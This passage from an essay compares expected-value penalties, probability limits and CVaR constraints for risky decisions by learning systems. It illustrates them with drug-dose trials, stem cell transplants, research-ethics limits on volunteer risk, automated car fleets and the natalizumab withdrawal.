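A decision-maker can also keep expected values and put a high enough price on death. Suppose dose A has a benefit of 1 and a death risk of 1 in 1,000, while dose B has a benefit of 0.9 and a death risk of 1 in 100,000. Let V be the cost of a death in the same units as the benefit. The expected values are

A: 1 − V/1,000

B: 0.9 − V/100,000.

B is better when the extra risk of A costs more than its extra benefit, or

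V × (1/1,000 − 1/100,000) > 0.1,

which means V must be greater than about 101. At a price of 1,000, for example, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.89. The decision-maker reaches the cautious answer without any limit on probability.

This objection is serious because a doctor can make the calculation separately for each patient, so that one patient's low risk does not offset another's high risk. In the hospital example, the problem came from a limit shared by 114 people, and assigning a penalty to each death would avoid it. The faults of a shared average therefore do not show that each decision needs a probability limit.

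A limit of 1 in 10,000 also selects dose B, but the two methods lead to different doses if A's benefit is larger. With a benefit of 50 and a penalty of 1,000, A is worth 49, far more than B. The limit still rules out A, however large its benefit.

A limit also ignores differences between risks below it. Suppose dose C has a benefit of 0.91 and a death risk of 1 in 11,000. A learner that maximises benefit within the limit would choose C over B, accepting nine times the risk of death for an extra benefit of 0.01. With a penalty of 1,000 for a death, C would score 0.82, so the learner would choose B. A designer who sets a limit probably needs a penalty as well.

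The penalty for a death must be finite, however. If it is infinite, every dose with any risk of death has an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation can't distinguish A from B.

Both methods also need an estimate of the risk of death, which an early trial can't provide. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 patients without a death to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, and most early trials have fewer than 100. The estimate has to come from animal studies, similar drugs and expert judgement, and an error in those sources can make a penalty for deaths fail as easily as a probability limit.

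### A patient who may die without treatment

Liaw and Plaut assume that losses have no bound but gains do, because a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit. This is reasonable for a healthy volunteer, but less so for a dying patient, whose life the treatment could save as well as endanger.

Systemic sclerosis is an autoimmune disease that scars the skin and internal organs. In some severe cases, doctors use strong chemotherapy to remove the faulty immune cells, then return the patient's own stem cells to rebuild the immune system. *Stem cell therapy in systemic sclerosis* (Sakkas, Simopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviews three randomised trials that compared this transplant with repeated doses of the drug cyclophosphamide, and gives survival figures for both treatments in two of the trials.

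| Trial | Deaths caused by the transplant | Survival with the transplant | Survival with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTIS | 10.1% in the first year | 83.5% at four years | 74% at four years |
| SCOT | 3% at four years | 86% at six years | 51% at six years |

If 100 patients like those in the ASTIS trial had the transplant, about ten would die from it, but nine or ten more would be alive after four years than if they had all taken the drug. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on deaths from treatment, or even a limit of 10%, would forbid the transplant, which is wrong for a patient who wants the best chance of survival.

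Defenders of a limit can reply that it should apply to the extra risk of death compared with the best alternative. In the ASTIS trial, the risk of death over four years was 16.5% with the transplant and 26% with the drug. The transplant's extra risk is minus 9.5 percentage points, so it meets the limit.

But the result now depends on the period. In the first year, the transplant caused eight deaths in the ASTIS trial and the drug caused none, according to *Interstitial lung disease associated with systemic sclerosis (SSc-ILD)*. A limit on deaths from treatment in that year would still rule out the transplant.

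The result also depends on what the transplant is compared with. Sakkas and colleagues report that a newer two-drug combination improved skin and lungs about as much as the transplant after two years, and was safer. In a recent Australian study, eligible patients who did not have a transplant did about as well over four years as those who had one. If these results hold up, the extra risk of a transplant could now be above zero for some patients.

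*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a trial design by Thall and Cook that models a drug's effectiveness and toxicity together to find the dose with the greatest overall benefit to patients. This suits gravely ill patients better than a limit on toxicity alone, but someone still has to decide how much toxicity a given benefit is worth.

Patients differ widely in how much risk they will accept. Tur and colleagues asked natalizumab patients to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to continue a drug with a given yearly risk of a serious side effect. The average score was 7.5 for a risk of 1 in 5,000 and 4.3 for 1 in 100. Scores for the higher risk had a standard deviation of 3.5, so opinions covered most of the scale. Any single limit would be too strict for some of these patients and too loose for others.

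### When other people get the benefit

In all these cases, the person at risk is also the person who may benefit. But a learner that tries something new often puts one person at risk to gain information that helps others, and a fixed penalty for death then no longer protects that person.

Suppose a new dose has a 50% chance of being better than the current one by 0.1 units per patient. To find out, doctors must test it on one volunteer, who has a 1% risk of death. If the dose proves better and safe, 1,000 later patients will receive it. Their expected gain is

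1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 units.

With a penalty of 1,000, the volunteer's risk subtracts 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units from the total, so a learner that adds up everyone's results will run the test. A penalty above 5,000 would prevent it, but the penalty would have to exceed 50,000 with 10,000 later patients and five million with a million. No fixed penalty protects the volunteer regardless of how many others benefit, whereas limiting the probability of harm to 1 in 10,000 does.

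Research ethicists have long disputed whether the volunteer should have such protection. Utilitarians hold the aggregate view, which says that a trial is acceptable if its expected benefits to everyone justify its risks and there is no less risky way to get those benefits. In *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, Segal and Wendler (2024) test this view with an extreme case. Ten adults join a study that gives each of them a 50% risk of death and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a small improvement in the treatment of a common illness.

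The study would kill five people on average. On the aggregate view, it is still worthwhile if the discovery would be worth more than 50,000 lives, because 50,000/10,000 = 5. The opposing view is that people are separate, so a gain to one does not compensate another who dies. Segal and Wendler consider the study unethical no matter how many people might benefit.

The World Medical Association (WMA) first adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, its ethical code for medical research, in 1964. The current version states that the aims of research "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants".

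Taken literally, this principle seems to rule out any study that exposes people to risk solely for the benefit of others, yet the Declaration allows such studies. Różyńska (2021), in *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously*, discusses two critics, Helgesson and Eriksson, who tried five readings of the principle and dismissed it as "a vacuous figure of speech". Różyńska objects that they never explain where their readings come from. In her reading, the principle protects participants from unacceptable risks and from being treated as mere instruments, and guides how other rules are interpreted. This supports an upper limit on risk but does not specify a numerical value for it.

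Most review committees regard some risks as too high even for consenting adults, although most regulations set no such limit and libertarians think none is needed. Segal and Wendler defend the committees by arguing that consent has limits. People make mistakes, and they would rarely gain from being able to authorise others to play Russian roulette with them, so they are better off without that power. Segal and Wendler reject the common explanation that deadly studies would damage public trust, because that explanation would allow a deadly study if the study stayed secret.

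Researchers have not agreed on a figure for the limit. Segal and Wendler compare a kidney biopsy, which has an estimated death risk of 0.0125% to 0.3%, with kidney donation, where the risk is 0.03% to 0.06%. They conclude that if people can consent to donate a kidney, they can also consent to a biopsy for research. The comparison is weak at the top of the biopsy range, which is five times the top of the donation range. However, the biopsy estimates come from people with kidney disease, and healthy volunteers may face less risk.

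*SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, a paper on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, lists other proposed risk limits for healthy people. One caps the risk of death at 1%, while a stricter one rules out infections that are irreversible, incurable or possibly fatal. Segal and Wendler acknowledge that moral theory alone can't decide between a limit of 1 in 8,000 and one of 1 in 10,000.

### A safer fleet that endangers some people

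The same dispute arises in automated driving. In a hypothetical city of one million people, each person has a 10 in 100,000 risk of dying in a crash each year, so 100 people die. A fleet of automated cars halves the risk for 900,000 people but doubles it for the other 100,000, perhaps because the cars are bad at recognising wheelchairs.

| Group | Deaths a year before | Deaths a year after |
|---|---|---|
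| 900,000 people at lower risk | 90 | 45 |
| 100,000 people at higher risk | 10 | 20 |
| Everyone | 100 | 65 |

A strict ban would give up the 35 lives the fleet saves each year. But the ten extra deaths fall on a group that gets no safety benefit and never agreed to the risk. When research won't benefit the participants and they are adults who can't consent, international guidelines allow it only if the risk is minimal or slightly above minimal. By the same reasoning, people who have not been asked should have at least as much protection as volunteers.

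That reasoning can't justify a ban on all risk to pedestrians, because human drivers also endanger them without their consent. A more defensible rule would be to consider only versions of the fleet that raise no one's risk by more than a small amount, and to choose the one that saves the most lives. If a fleet lowers everyone's risk, the aggregate and individual views agree, and only uncertainty about the estimates remains.

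Both the table and the ethical argument concern each person's total risk, which may come from many decisions. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on each dose from an insulin pump would allow about ten failures per user each year. The premises therefore support a limit on each person's total risk, and support a limit on each decision only as a way to meet it. In a trial with one dose per patient, the two limits are the same. In driving, a limit on each manoeuvre is more practical because a car can't add up the risks that a pedestrian has faced from every other car.

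### How far the cost exceeds the threshold

A limit on the probability of exceeding a harm threshold doesn't account for how far the harm goes beyond it. Suppose the threshold is 1 and drugs D and E both have a harm score of 0.5 in 99% of patients. In the remaining 1%, D scores 1.2, perhaps a day of vomiting, and E scores 50, perhaps liver failure.

| Measure | Drug D | Drug E |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding the threshold | 1% | 1% |
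| Expected cost | 0.507 | 0.995 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% (CVaR) | 1.2 | 50 |

Both drugs meet a realised-cost constraint with δ = 1% and a limit of 1 on expected cost. Only CVaR, the average cost of the worst cases, clearly separates them, and a CVaR limit of 2 would permit D but not E.

CVaR is useful only when harm comes in degrees. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), a simulated robot can exceed a speed limit by different amounts, but the safety measure for navigation is either 0 or 1. If death counts as 1, survival counts as 0, and the probability of death is 1 in 10,000, the average of the worst 1% of outcomes is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. A limit on that average is therefore a limit on the probability of death, multiplied by 100.

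CVaR is also hard to estimate for very rare harm. With 10,000 patients, an estimate of the worst one in 10,000 depends on a single patient. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that such estimates become unstable when the permitted violation rate is very small, and proposes a constraint based on Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and variance. Its estimates are more stable, but the constraint can be extremely conservative. For a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, it requires a margin of 100 standard deviations, which would reduce the permitted dose in the earlier example to 0.02, compared with 0.32 under the sub-Gaussian rule.

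A simpler remedy is to set several thresholds. The designer could allow a 1% chance of a cost above 1 but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a cost above 10. Drug D would pass and drug E would fail. The European rule for healthy volunteers similarly requires dosing to stop after one serious reaction but allows one severe reaction that is not serious.

### The cost of caution

Even a realised-cost constraint doesn't rule out catastrophe, because δ is greater than zero. If noise can be arbitrarily large, reducing δ towards zero makes the noise margin grow without limit and the permitted dose shrink towards zero. The learner can therefore eliminate the drug's risk only by not giving it.

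Withholding a drug can also do harm, as the withdrawal of natalizumab did. The drug reduced relapses by 67% in trials, according to *Updates and advances in multiple sclerosis neurotherapeutics*. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that natalizumab appeared about twice as effective as its competitors and carried a PML risk of about 1 in 1,000.

As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 patients would each have one relapse a year without treatment. Natalizumab would prevent about 670 relapses a year, and a competitor half as effective would prevent about 335. Over the 16 months when natalizumab was off the market, it would have prevented about 450 more relapses than the competitor. At the estimated risk, it would also have caused about one case of PML.

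One such infection is hard to weigh against 450 relapses, because patients often recover from a relapse but PML can kill. The FDA decided that the benefits outweighed the risk for patients whom other drugs had failed. According to the trade publication FDAnews, an official called this a "judgment call", and the agency acknowledged that there would be deaths. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of PML would have kept the drug off the market.

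The first estimate proved too low for long-term use. By June 2016, doctors had reported 664 cases among about 152,500 patients, or just over 4 per 1,000, according to *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab discontinuation in patients with multiple sclerosis?* Some of the delay helped protect patients, because the pause gave researchers time to re-examine trial participants for further cases, and the drug returned with compulsory registration, a brain scan before treatment and regular check-ups.

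Caution can also leave patients undertreated, as it did about half of those in the simulated 3+3 trials. And if it keeps a learner from exploring, later patients may never get the better dose.

Delay also leads to deaths. If a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, six more months of testing would mean 500 more deaths. If only one such drug in ten works, the expected loss is still 50 lives. On the aggregate view, the extra testing is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that many deaths. On the individual view, researchers have a special duty to the people they experiment on, but the patients who die waiting are individuals too. The separateness of people explains why a volunteer isn't a mere means to save those patients, but it doesn't make the patients' deaths count for less.

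One downside of caution with automated cars is that people make some journeys with human drivers instead. If the crash rates in Waymo's comparison hold for those journeys, each million miles driven by humans instead of Waymo's cars would add about three injury crashes.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Suppose a car on a motorway detects an object that has a one in a million chance of being a person. If the limit for hitting someone is one in ten million, the car must brake hard. But if braking hard has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an injury crash with the car behind, it is ten times as likely to hurt someone as driving on. The limit has to apply to braking too, and since neither option meets it, the car needs a rule for choosing the less harmful one.
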